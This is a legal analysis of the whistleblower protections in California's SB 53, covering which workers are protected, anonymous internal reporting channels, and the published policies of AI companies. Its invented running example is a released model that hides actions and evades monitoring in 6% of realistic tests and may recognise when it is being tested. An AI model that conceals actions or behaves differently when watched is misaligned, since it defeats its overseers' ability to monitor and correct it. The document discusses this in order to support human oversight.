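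The evaluator also has to know that the company missed the deadline. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define "discover" for themselves, so the evaluator may count the 15 days from a different date than the company does. Incident reports are confidential, so the evaluator also may not know whether the company filed one. LawAI expects this confidentiality to give developers a reason to tell employees about the reports they file, so that employees don't go to the attorney general unnecessarily.

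**C. The missed reassessment.** Suppose the framework commits the company to repeating its risk assessment within 30 days of learning that a released model evades monitoring more often than the company believed. The evaluator sends management the 6% result on day 40, and by day 75 nobody has started the assessment. The evaluator can make the case with the framework, a dated email and the absence of a new assessment. Ganz and Koch are right that the statute itself requires no update, but the company imposed this duty on itself in its framework.

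The company's best reply would be that another team had done the reassessment without telling the evaluator, or that under its framework it only "aims" to do one. The evaluator could check both points before reporting, and the report might still qualify if the evaluator had good reason to think no reassessment had taken place.

In this variant, a report about a missed deadline can also give the authorities the misalignment evidence, because the evaluator has to describe the 6% result to explain why the company's promise to reassess the model applied. The evaluator doesn't have to argue that the result could lead to 51 casualties.

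**D. The omitted result.** Now suppose the evaluator ran the realistic tests ten days before release, and the company published only the 0.2% result. If the company's framework treats alignment tests as part of its catastrophic risk assessments, a transparency report that omits the worse result looks incomplete. The company would struggle to call the omission a redaction, because it would normally have to describe and justify any redaction.

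If the framework does not cover alignment tests, the evaluator can turn to the ban on misleading statements. Suppose the system card presents the 0.2% as evidence that the model is unlikely to escape control, while the company knows that a more realistic test produced thirty times as much concealment. The company could claim good faith if the people who wrote the card had not seen that result. But the good-faith exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable, and it may not have been if the company published the figure without asking its own evaluators for their latest results.

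The legislative history supports protecting an evaluator who reveals an omitted test result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill extended whistleblower protection to disclosures about falsehoods or misrepresentations in large developers' frameworks and transparency reports. Revealing an omitted result is close to that kind of disclosure. The committee also compared the reports' purpose to the lesson of the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

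### Does the act protect warnings before anyone is hurt?

Winshell argues in his San Francisco Public Press article that SB 53 mostly fails to protect warnings given before harm occurs. He says the final amendments protect reports about only four types of critical safety incident, three of which require actual injury or death. He describes the fourth as accurately predicting a mass-casualty event or extreme financial damage. The article's comparison of whistleblower laws lists reports made before harm under SB 53 as "Not protected".

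LawAI reads the act differently, arguing that the reasonable-cause standard encourages employees to raise concerns before concrete harm occurs. Ganz and Koch likewise write that covered employees can report the "very existence" of a catastrophic risk.

The statute's text supports LawAI and Ganz and Koch on this point. Section 1107.1, which lists what employees may report, does not mention critical safety incidents. In the whistleblower chapter, the term helps define who is covered, and a covered employee's report need not involve an incident. The danger ground covers developer activities that pose a danger, and a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of future harm. The violation ground requires no harm. The fourth type of incident requires that a model has already deceived its developer, so it is not a prediction either.

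The bill's history also supports this reading. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2025 version already protected employees who reported "critical risks". In September, Wiener's statement in the Assembly committee's analysis described protection for an employee who discloses that a developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". The committee noted that late amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm. Those categories determine which incidents companies must report and help determine which employees are covered, but Winshell seems to have treated them as a list of what employees may report.

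Luskin's criticism contains a similar confusion. The act doesn't require a concern to result in a critical safety incident before employees may report it, but she objects as if it did. She also lists only three types of incident, leaving out deception. Her separate objection, that the catastrophic-risk threshold is too high, does concern what employees may report.

The wording may make some reports after harm harder to protect under the danger ground, because the developer's activities must "pose" a danger, in the present tense. If a model caused a disaster and the company then withdrew it and fixed the fault, the danger might be over, and the employee might need to show a violation instead, such as a failure to report the disaster to the state. When Winshell asked Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected employees who report before harm occurs, though, Wiener replied, "I think it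 would be before or after."

Winshell's criticism is much stronger for smaller harms. Suppose an employee warns that a model controlling warehouse robots might escape control and kill one worker. If this happened, it would be a critical safety incident. But the warning would not qualify under the danger ground, because one death is far below the threshold, or under the violation ground if the company had broken no rule. LawAI similarly says that the act doesn't protect people who warn of the risk of critical safety incidents. That is right for the warehouse example but too broad for incidents large enough to count as catastrophic.

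Other whistleblower laws would treat the warehouse warning differently. LawAI notes that New York's protections cover significant harm to even a single person. The federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws that Winshell examined protect reports of any safety hazard. Compared with those laws, SB 53 leaves most early warnings unprotected, but the ones it protects include warnings of the largest harms.

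### Whether anyone can estimate such a risk

Even an employee who fears a catastrophe may not be able to say how large it would be. LawAI calls catastrophic risk a "difficult-to-calculate bar" and worries that it will discourage employees from reporting, because AI risks are new and uncertain. Luskin calls the threshold arbitrary, ambiguous and difficult to prove, and expects companies to exploit its wording in court. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and have to prove that a risk would cause at least the required damage.

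Industry groups objected to the same provision for a different reason. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called the danger ground's terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a bright line. They argued that researchers working on new technology may disagree significantly about which actions are risky, and that existing law already protected employees who reported violations. Although these groups wanted less protection, they agreed with critics who wanted more that the threshold would be hard to apply.

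Rosenberg's version of the objection overstates what an employee must show. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 people being killed or injured, not proof that this will happen or even that it probably will. In the grid example, the evaluator could point to the concealment rate, the customers' use of the model and past blackouts that harmed people, while saying that they don't know the probability. Reporting the danger could still have been reasonable even if it later turned out to be much smaller.

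A court that looked to the act's purpose would have reason to accept such a case. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and waiting too long may leave society exposed. Requiring employees to have precise estimates before they speak would defeat that purpose, since the missing estimates are part of the evidence the state lacks. But the statute's threshold of 50 people would apply even under a liberal construction, and an employee who describes only a risk to ten people would not meet it.

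The reasonable-cause standard is also less helpful to an employee who is still deciding whether to report. A court would apply it only after the employee had reported and the company had retaliated. Before then, the employee has to guess what a judge would find reasonable to believe about a kind of accident that may never have happened, under a law that has been in force for less than a year. LawAI's concern about discouraging reports therefore still applies even if its reading of the legal standard is correct.

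The company's own documents could make the guess easier. If its risk assessment had judged the risk of losing control of the model acceptable partly because the model concealed actions in only 0.2% of test runs, the evaluator could argue that the new result undermined the company's own explanation of why that catastrophe was unlikely. If the company had never considered such a catastrophe, the evaluator would have to construct the scenario alone and would find it much harder to answer the objection that nobody can estimate the risk.

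## Which workers are protected

In the variants above, the evaluator was a covered employee. SB 53 gives other employees less protection and contractors none, so whether someone can safely report the 6% result depends partly on their job.

### Two tiers of employees

Covered employees can report both dangers and violations, while other employees, under section 1102.5, can report only violations. Section 1107.1(j) of the new chapter confirms that those violations include breaches of SB 53.

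The difference matters most when the company has broken no rule. Suppose a training engineer who is not a covered employee learns of the 6% result. If the company has skipped a reassessment it promised in its framework, the engineer can report this to the attorney general, as the evaluator can. If the company made no such promise, only the evaluator has a chance of protection, and only by connecting the result to a specific catastrophe.

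The engineer could give the result to a covered colleague to report, because SB 53 doesn't require covered employees to have discovered the information themselves. But it wouldn't protect the engineer from punishment for passing the result on. The engineer might have to rely on California's common-law rule against firings that violate public policy, which Luskin believes gives AI employees significant rights.

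### What "responsible" could mean

SB 53 doesn't explain which employees are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI describes a broad reading that could include a substantial share of a developer's staff. The Labor Code counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to property loss, so anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of one. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only the members who deal specifically with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

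The enacted text of SB 53 doesn't support limiting protection by rank. It lets a covered employee report to "another covered employee who has authority to investigate", which implies that some covered employees have no such authority. The definition of a covered employee also uses the words "assessing, managing, *or* addressing", so a junior evaluator who assesses risk can qualify without managing anything. The San Francisco Public Press, however, reads the definition as limited to critical safety roles and excluding thousands of low- and mid-level staff.

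Courts must construe the act liberally, which also favors a broad reading. Still, the definition can't include everyone at the company, because section 1107.1(j) refers to employees who are not covered. The most natural dividing line is whether the person's job includes dealing with these risks. An engineer who is repairing a billing system and notices the model hiding an action would probably not qualify, even if the engineer's evidence were as good as the evaluator's.

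A company's own documents could settle many disputes over who is covered. If a job description or the company's framework gives a team the task of identifying critical safety incidents, the company could hardly deny that the team's members are covered. Developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, either through workplace notices or by sending each of them a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. An employee could use a personal notice as evidence of being covered, though it would be weaker evidence if the company had sent the notice to everyone.

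The act doesn't say whether a covered employee stays covered after changing jobs within the company. If management moved the evaluator to a product team before the evaluator reported the 6%, the company could argue that the evaluator was no longer covered.

### Where each kind of worker stands

The table assumes that the person works in California unless it says otherwise.

| Person | Evidence they may have | Protection for reporting a danger | Protection for reporting a violation |
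|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment evaluator | Test results, including unpublished ones | Very probably | Yes |
| Employee who monitors released models | Logs of the model's behavior in real use | Probably, if the job includes watching for deception or loss of control | Yes |
| Interpretability researcher | Signs inside the model that it recognizes tests | Probably, if the company uses the work to assess risk | Yes |
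| Training engineer | Behavior during training, and the results of attempted fixes | Doubtful, unless the job includes correcting such behavior | Yes |
| Contracted red-teamer | Attacks that made the model misbehave | No, unless a court finds that they are really an employee | No, with the same exception |
| Outside evaluation organization | Independent test results | No | Not for the organization, but perhaps for its employees |
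| Former employee | Anything learned before leaving | Unclear | Unclear |
| Employee outside California | Any of the above | Probably not | Probably not |

The definition covers employees who assess the *risk* of a critical safety incident, so it should include alignment evaluators who work only on tests designed to elicit deception. Deception in such a test is not a critical safety incident, and a company could cite this to exclude them, but the tests exist to estimate how the model will behave elsewhere.

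Employees who monitor released models are the most likely to see an actual critical safety incident. Those who check whether the model is deceiving the company's monitoring system, or whether customers are using it to design weapons, are dealing with risks on the act's list. Removing spam accounts doesn't involve those risks, so if the logs happened to show the model concealing its actions, an employee with that job could report only violations.

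Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They might find that the model internally distinguishes tests from real work, which would help explain why the evaluator's realistic tests produced more concealment. If the company relies on such research in its risk assessments, the researcher has a good claim to be covered. A basic researcher who has no part in those assessments has a weaker claim. Coverage varies even more among training engineers. One who adjusts the training to stop a model from hiding actions is addressing the risk directly, while one who keeps the computers running probably isn't.

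LawAI also notes that SB 53 does not clearly cover employees responsible for complying with the transparency rules. The person who compiles a transparency report may know better than anyone what it leaves out, but would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection when reporting the omission.

### Contractors, outside evaluators and former employees

LawAI says that frontier AI companies frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and that neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects them. A contractor who worked full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they were really an employee. Section 2775 of the Labor Code supports this argument by presuming that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise, though the code contains many exceptions. But the contractor would have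 to report before knowing whether the law protected them.

An outside evaluation organization, such as METR, has no protection from a developer's retaliation, whether it reports a problem or helps a government investigation. A developer could respond to an unwelcome report by ending the organization's access to its models. The organization's employees have a little more protection. Section 1102.5 doesn't explicitly require the violation to be the employer's own, so an employee who told the attorney general that a developer had broken SB 53 could argue that the organization may not punish them for it.

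Any member of the public, including contractors, outside evaluators and former employees, may report a critical safety incident to OES. But OES is required to review only developers' reports, and the act doesn't protect members of the public who report an incident. A confidentiality agreement might also forbid them to report it.

SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. An evaluator who reports and is then fired can sue, because they were an employee when they reported. The outcome is less clear if the evaluator resigns before reporting. If the company had them sign a confidentiality agreement while they worked there, it may have violated the act's ban on contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. But if they signed the agreement after leaving, or the company retaliated with a bad reference, the company could argue that the act protects only current employees.

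LawAI says that California's whistleblower law covers employees outside the state only if their employment contract is under California law. This probably excludes many researchers at Google DeepMind, which is based in London. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees who work remotely, but it doesn't say whether this includes people in other states. An evaluator in Seattle with a California contract would have a reasonable argument for protection, while one in London with a British contract would have to rely on British law.

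### How the definition narrowed

Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The March version of SB 53 was also broad and would have protected any employee of a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The committee reasoned that most government bodies can't evaluate AI models well without inside information, and that insiders can recognize risks outsiders might miss. That reasoning applies to training engineers as well as alignment evaluators.

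By July, the bill also covered some outsiders. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July 16 hearing, describes protections for employees and contractors. It also describes a ban on contracts that would stop outside organizations that helped assess or manage catastrophic risk, or their employees, from reporting to the authorities. The ban did not cover retaliation, so a developer could still have stopped working with an organization that reported it.

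The July version would also have required transparency reports to disclose any limits on what outside evaluators could tell the public or the government. The enacted law requires a summary of how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not require companies to disclose such limits. Customers reading a system card might therefore not learn that the evaluators had agreed to keep their results secret.

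The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and that amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025 limited protection to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version, still mentions contractors, while the Legislature's analysis of the September 5 version lists their removal among recent amendments. But the earlier analysis repeats its passage about contractors almost word for word from July, so contractors may have lost protection slightly sooner.

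An officer can still qualify if they are an employee responsible for managing these risks. An outside director generally can't, even though large developers must share the reports from their anonymous internal process with directors every quarter. An outside director who read the evaluator's report this way and took it to the attorney general would have no protection under SB 53.

Lawmakers may not have realized how much the new definition could exclude. On September 11, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen significant changes that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list includes the removal of contractors but not the new limit on which employees qualify, unless a general item about narrower definitions covers it. The Legislature's analysis of the September 5 version also summarizes the protection as applying to "an employee", without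 any limit.

A training engineer could cite these documents in court to argue for a broad reading. But the committee described the limit elsewhere in its analysis, and the Legislature's summary seems to be based on an older version of the bill, since it uses "critical risk", a term the bill had dropped.

It isn't clear who asked for the limit. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had been involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's staff to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

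### Arguments for and against the narrower definition

Gandhi defended the compromise to the San Francisco Public Press, saying that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the companies wanted to keep their trade secrets safe. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed having any special whistleblower rule for one industry, according to the Legislature's analysis of the September 5 version. LawAI argues that employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents are probably the best placed to assess risks, so their reports should be better informed.

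The risk to trade secrets doesn't justify excluding most employees from SB 53's whistleblower protections. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to competitors or journalists. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and state officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sending the reports to other parts of government. Employees who aren't covered can still report violations, and their reports could contain just as many secrets. The risk is a stronger reason to exclude contractors, who may work for several competing developers.

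Specialists can usually judge a risk better, as LawAI says, but other workers may notice it first. A training engineer might see a model conceal an action months before an evaluator designs a test for it. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes reports from people who know too little to have good grounds for concern.

Critics wanted much broader coverage. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the widest possible definition best protects whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that lawmakers had narrowed the protection to certain people in certain parts of a company.

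The governor's expert report supports these critics. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it emphasized that insiders help expose misconduct and identify systemic risks, and it recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The experts also observed, in a passage that the bill's supporters quoted to the Legislature, that risky actions may violate a company's policies without violating any law. They wrote that policymakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

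SB 53's protection for reports of danger and its good-faith standard for anonymous internal reports partly follow this advice. But the act leaves out contractors and third parties, for whom the case for protection is especially strong. Companies hire some of them specifically to find dangerous behavior, and they can't safely report even a clear violation.

The federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws that the San Francisco Public Press compared with SB 53 all protect contractors, and California's health care law protects even patients who report unsafe care. Luskin points to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. The federal bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

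### New York's broader rule

New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the full text of the relevant provision, section 740 of New York's Labor Law. The provision defines "employee" to include former employees and people who work as independent contractors to further the employer's business, unless those contractors are employers themselves.

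Section 740 protects workers who report a violation of a law, rule or regulation. It also protects workers who report a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice breaks no law. FindLaw's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* shows the section as of January 1, 2026.

New York's section 740 has no casualty threshold and does not limit protection to particular kinds of AI incident. It also covers reports that fall outside the worker's job duties. Suppose two training engineers at the same developer, one in San Francisco and one in New York, learn that the model could switch off an alarm at a hospital and kill three patients. If the company had broken no law, section 740 would protect the New York engineer's report, but SB 53 would not protect the San Francisco engineer's. The danger must still be specific,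 so the 6% result alone might not be enough in New York either.

A covered employee in California can go straight to the attorney general, but workers in New York must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem before going to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe that the employer would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The evaluator in the invented case would probably satisfy the New York rule, having already told management about the 6%.

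Section 740 also protects only reports about the worker's own employer. A freelance red-teamer whom a developer hires directly can therefore qualify, but an employee of an outside evaluation organization who reports the developer probably can't.

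## Reporting anonymously inside the company

The evaluator in the invented case has already told management openly about the 6% result, without success. Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code requires large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously and receive monthly updates. The developer must share these reports with its officers and directors.

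### What the process must include

Section 1107.1(d), reproduced by FindLaw, requires frontier developers of any size to notify covered employees of their rights under the section, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving them written notice each year. A company that posts notices must also give an equivalent notice to new covered employees and, periodically, to those who work remotely. These rights presumably include the anonymous reporting process, but the act doesn't expressly require the notice to explain how to use it.

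A covered employee may use the process if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a danger or violation of the kinds described earlier. The act doesn't specify a form for the process, so a company can choose a telephone line, a website or a locked box. The act requires monthly updates on "the status of the large frontier developer's investigation" and on the actions taken in response, which implies that there must be an investigation, although the act doesn't directly order one. A company that never investigated would have difficulty showing that its process was reasonable.

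The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. LawAI considers this the most important feature of the channel because it gives the board an accurate view of employees' concerns and lets it oversee the channel.

If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company has no duty to share it with that person, but the exception doesn't forbid the company from doing so. The exception also doesn't mention managers below officer rank, so a head of testing who suppressed a result could end up helping to investigate the complaint about it.

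### A timeline for the invented case

The timeline follows the variant in which the company skips a reassessment that its framework promised within 30 days. The dates are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Days since release | Event | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 | 0 | The company releases the model with a system card giving the 0.2% figure | SB 53's transparency rules |
| February 22 | 40 | The evaluator finds the 6% rate and tells management | None |
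| March 24 | 70 | The time for a new assessment runs out, and nobody has started one | The company's framework |
| March 29 | 75 | The evaluator reports the missed assessment and the 6% anonymously | None; the evaluator may choose not to |
| April 29 | 106 | The first monthly update is due | Section 1107.1(e) |
| May 29 | 136 | The second update is due | Section 1107.1(e) |
| June 29 | 167 | The third update is due | Section 1107.1(e) |
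| June 30 | 168 | Last day for the company to share the report with officers and directors | Section 1107.1(e) |

The June 30 date assumes that "quarter" means a calendar quarter and that the company had already shared the first quarter's reports before March 29. With calendar quarters, the wait could be twice as long. If a company briefed its directors on April 1 and not again until September 30, it would have briefed them once in each quarter, but a report filed on April 2 would have waited 181 days.

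The act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so the company could truthfully say in every monthly update that the matter was under review and that it had taken no action. When the investigation ends, section 1107.1 doesn't require the company to publish the result or revise its safety assessment. In this example, the company owes a new assessment because its framework promised one, and the anonymous report adds nothing to that duty. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, commented on an early draft of the bill in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*. It recommended requiring companies to tell regulators about risks identified through internal channels, but the enacted section doesn't include that requirement.

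Because of the report, the company's directors should have learned of the 6% by June 30, so they could not plead ignorance if the company went on quoting the 0.2% figure to customers. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about compliance with the framework, even when they aren't public, so an update claiming that the reassessment was finished when nobody had started it could itself violate the law.

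AIWI also expected the monthly updates to leave a written record that could matter in a lawsuit. A company that stopped sending them would violate the Labor Code, and any employee could report that violation under section 1102.5. LawAI notes that employees can choose between internal and external channels, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the updates before reporting externally.

### How an anonymous person receives updates

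Because a company can't email someone whose name it doesn't know, it usually uses an outside reporting platform that gives each reporter a case number and a password. The evaluator would log in with these a few weeks later, find a message from the investigator, and reply on the platform. The investigator could then ask which version of the test produced the 6% without learning who had run it. If the evaluator lost the password, the company would have no way to reach them.

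OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes an Integrity Line through which the company and an anonymous employee can exchange messages. The company may ask for more information or a meeting, and the employee may refuse. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would reveal the person's identity. That assurance concerns the reporting line, and an employee who opened the line on a work laptop might still leave a trace in the company's network records.

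### When too few people know the finding

Even a perfect platform can't hide who had access to the information. If eight people saw the evaluator's results, a manager guessing at random would have a 12.5% chance of identifying the whistleblower, even without other clues. If two of them had left the company before the report arrived, the chance would rise to 16.7%.

Managers usually have clues that make one of the eight people a more likely author than the others. Here, the evaluator ran the test, sent management the result and argued for publishing it. Suppose a manager therefore thinks the evaluator is ten times as likely to have written the report as any of the other seven. The manager would then put the chance that the evaluator wrote it at 10 in 17, or about 59%. Anonymity therefore best protects someone who has not yet complained openly, but most people complain openly first.

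The evaluator could write a vaguer report, stating only that the company had missed a promised reassessment. Perhaps fifty people, instead of eight, would have known enough to write that. But an investigator would find it harder to check, and the directors might never read about the 6%. The details that make a misalignment finding convincing, such as the test settings and the number of runs, also identify its author.

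LawAI thinks that companies will probably be able to identify reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and notes that nothing expressly bars companies from trying. An employee could argue that if managers try to find out who sent a report, the process doesn't let staff report "anonymously" or isn't reasonable. That argument has a fair chance because courts must construe the act liberally, but the employee would be making it after the company had identified the reporter. Opening the channel to all employees would help less than LawAI suggests if only eight people had seen the results.

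Managers can also guess wrong and punish a colleague who reported nothing. Section 1102.5 protects employees whom the employer believes to have disclosed a violation. Section 1107.1 has no similar wording, so a colleague wrongly suspected of reporting a danger, but no legal violation, might have no claim under it. The person who did write the report also faces a difficulty in a retaliation case, because the company can say it never knew who wrote it.

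### What makes a process "reasonable"

SB 53 requires a "reasonable internal process" but doesn't define the term. LawAI points out that the in-house legal team, or an executive who might be the subject of a report, could run the reporting channel. It also notes that the act doesn't specify a confidentiality policy.

A company has good reason to involve its lawyers, who can tell whether a late incident report breaks the law. But they owe their duty to the company, not the employee. They may also direct the investigation so that their communications about it are privileged, which means the company can refuse to hand them over in a lawsuit. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide from a publisher for California lawyers, advises attorneys to consider privilege when preserving investigative materials and also recommends detailed logs of complaints and remedies.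 Privilege would not cover the underlying facts, so the attorney general could still demand the test results that show the 6%, but perhaps not a lawyer's memo about them.

The word "reasonable" also leaves open whether the people investigating a report must be technically competent. AIWI criticized the draft for setting no minimum standards for investigations and not providing for outside experts to assess claims. A compliance officer who can't judge whether realistic tests are simply harder will probably ask the alignment team, which may include both the evaluator and the managers who shelved the result.

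The act also lets employees use the channel if they report in good faith, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI notes that an employee can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under that section if the company identifies and punishes them. For example, an evaluator might see one strange log entry, sincerely fear that the model is escaping control, and report it without checking for an ordinary bug. If a court found the fear sincere but unreasonable, the company would have had to send the evaluator monthly updates but would not have broken section 1107.1 by firing them.

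Protection also depends on who receives the report. Section 1107.1 protects internal reports to someone with authority over the employee, or to another *covered* employee who can investigate or correct the problem. An employee who investigates reports about catastrophic risk is arguably addressing that risk and therefore covered, but a company could dispute this if a general ethics office handled every kind of complaint. For reports of violations, section 1102.5 avoids this problem because it protects reports to any employee with authority to investigate.

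### What the companies have published

SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their internal policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one anyway.

**OpenAI.** In a statement accompanying its policy, OpenAI (2026) says its Integrity Line began in April 2024. The company first published a whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. The January 12, 2026 version of the policy puts the Compliance team in charge of the line. It covers contractors as well as employees, and mentions the attorney general's hotline as a place to report breaches of SB 53.

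Under the new policy, OpenAI handles misconduct reports and AI safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can escalate the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board, and it tells the employee when the review has ended. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

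Whether a report is classed as misconduct or as a safety concern could therefore change how an evaluator at OpenAI learns of its progress. An intentional breach of the company's safety policies, or any breach of SB 53, counts as misconduct. A worrying test result counts as a safety concern, and Compliance might close the case after finding that the right executives had seen the 6% and decided to do nothing. Under SB 53, if the evaluator believes in good faith that the result indicates a danger covered by the act, the company must provide monthly updates on its investigation, however it classifies the report.

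AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has made public. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and found that the new one at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the review.

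AIWI also found no explicit commitment to monthly updates throughout an investigation, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this in practice. The act applies regardless of what the policy omits, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know to expect a second update. AIWI counts the lack of an annual notice as another gap, though the act lets a company post notices instead.

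The policy lets employees report more than SB 53 does. It covers any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers or society, with no casualty threshold, and forbids retaliation for raising one. That ban may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly, and that US technology companies typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

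In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and the reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. Reports about that officer's behavior go to Anthropic's president. AIWI thinks research partners and evaluation organizations can use the channel too.

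The policy covers only part of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic's framework under the act is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee who found a breach of the framework alone couldn't tell from the published policy whether to use this channel. According to AIWI, Anthropic says that separate policies, then unpublished, cover violations of law and other misconduct. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions, but describes the anonymous channel as a way to report violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

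The Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives the reports, knows the policy well. But he is also an executive with a stake in how the policy is implemented, so he has an interest in complaints about its implementation even when nobody accuses him personally. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its whistleblowing policy and have it reviewed internally and externally, which AIWI calls a first among frontier AI companies.

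AIWI reported in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. They had disclosed fragments of them. The July 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) lists Google's code of conduct, Meta's code of conduct and Meta's online reporting line among its sources. Also in July 2025, xAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) that it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees.

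Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from that November, also graded the policies, partly from companies' answers to the institute's survey. Google averaged 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Scores on individual items ran as high as 10, so even the top averages were poor. Publishing a policy had little to do with its quality in these grades. Google led narrowly despite scoring 2 for making its policy accessible, while OpenAI scored 10 for that but only 3 for the range of people protected. The grades came before SB 53 took effect and before both published policies discussed above, except for OpenAI's older version.

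A company's policy can also look better than its conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said that the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. According to The Information, OpenAI once required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, but has since dropped the practice. An evaluator deciding whether to trust an anonymous channel would have reason to give such episodes more weight than a policy's wording. Outsiders have less evidence about xAI, because it didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey.

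### Whether internal reporting leads firms to correct problems

Other industries have used anonymous channels for much longer. Section 301 of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have procedures for confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting. Even so, Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counted 244 companies since 2008 that had admitted that a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline was a material weakness in their controls.

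*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence. It analyzes nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, using data from a company that supplies reporting systems. It compares firms whose employees used the systems more with firms whose employees used them less.

Firms that made more use of their internal reporting systems tended to have fewer legal problems. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the difference between an average firm and one in the top sixth, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

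In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of the research, Stubben and Welch (2018) argue that a large number of reports is a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early, and doesn't necessarily mean a firm has more problems. If that applies to AI developers, a board that receives no anonymous reports for a year shouldn't assume that its models are safe.

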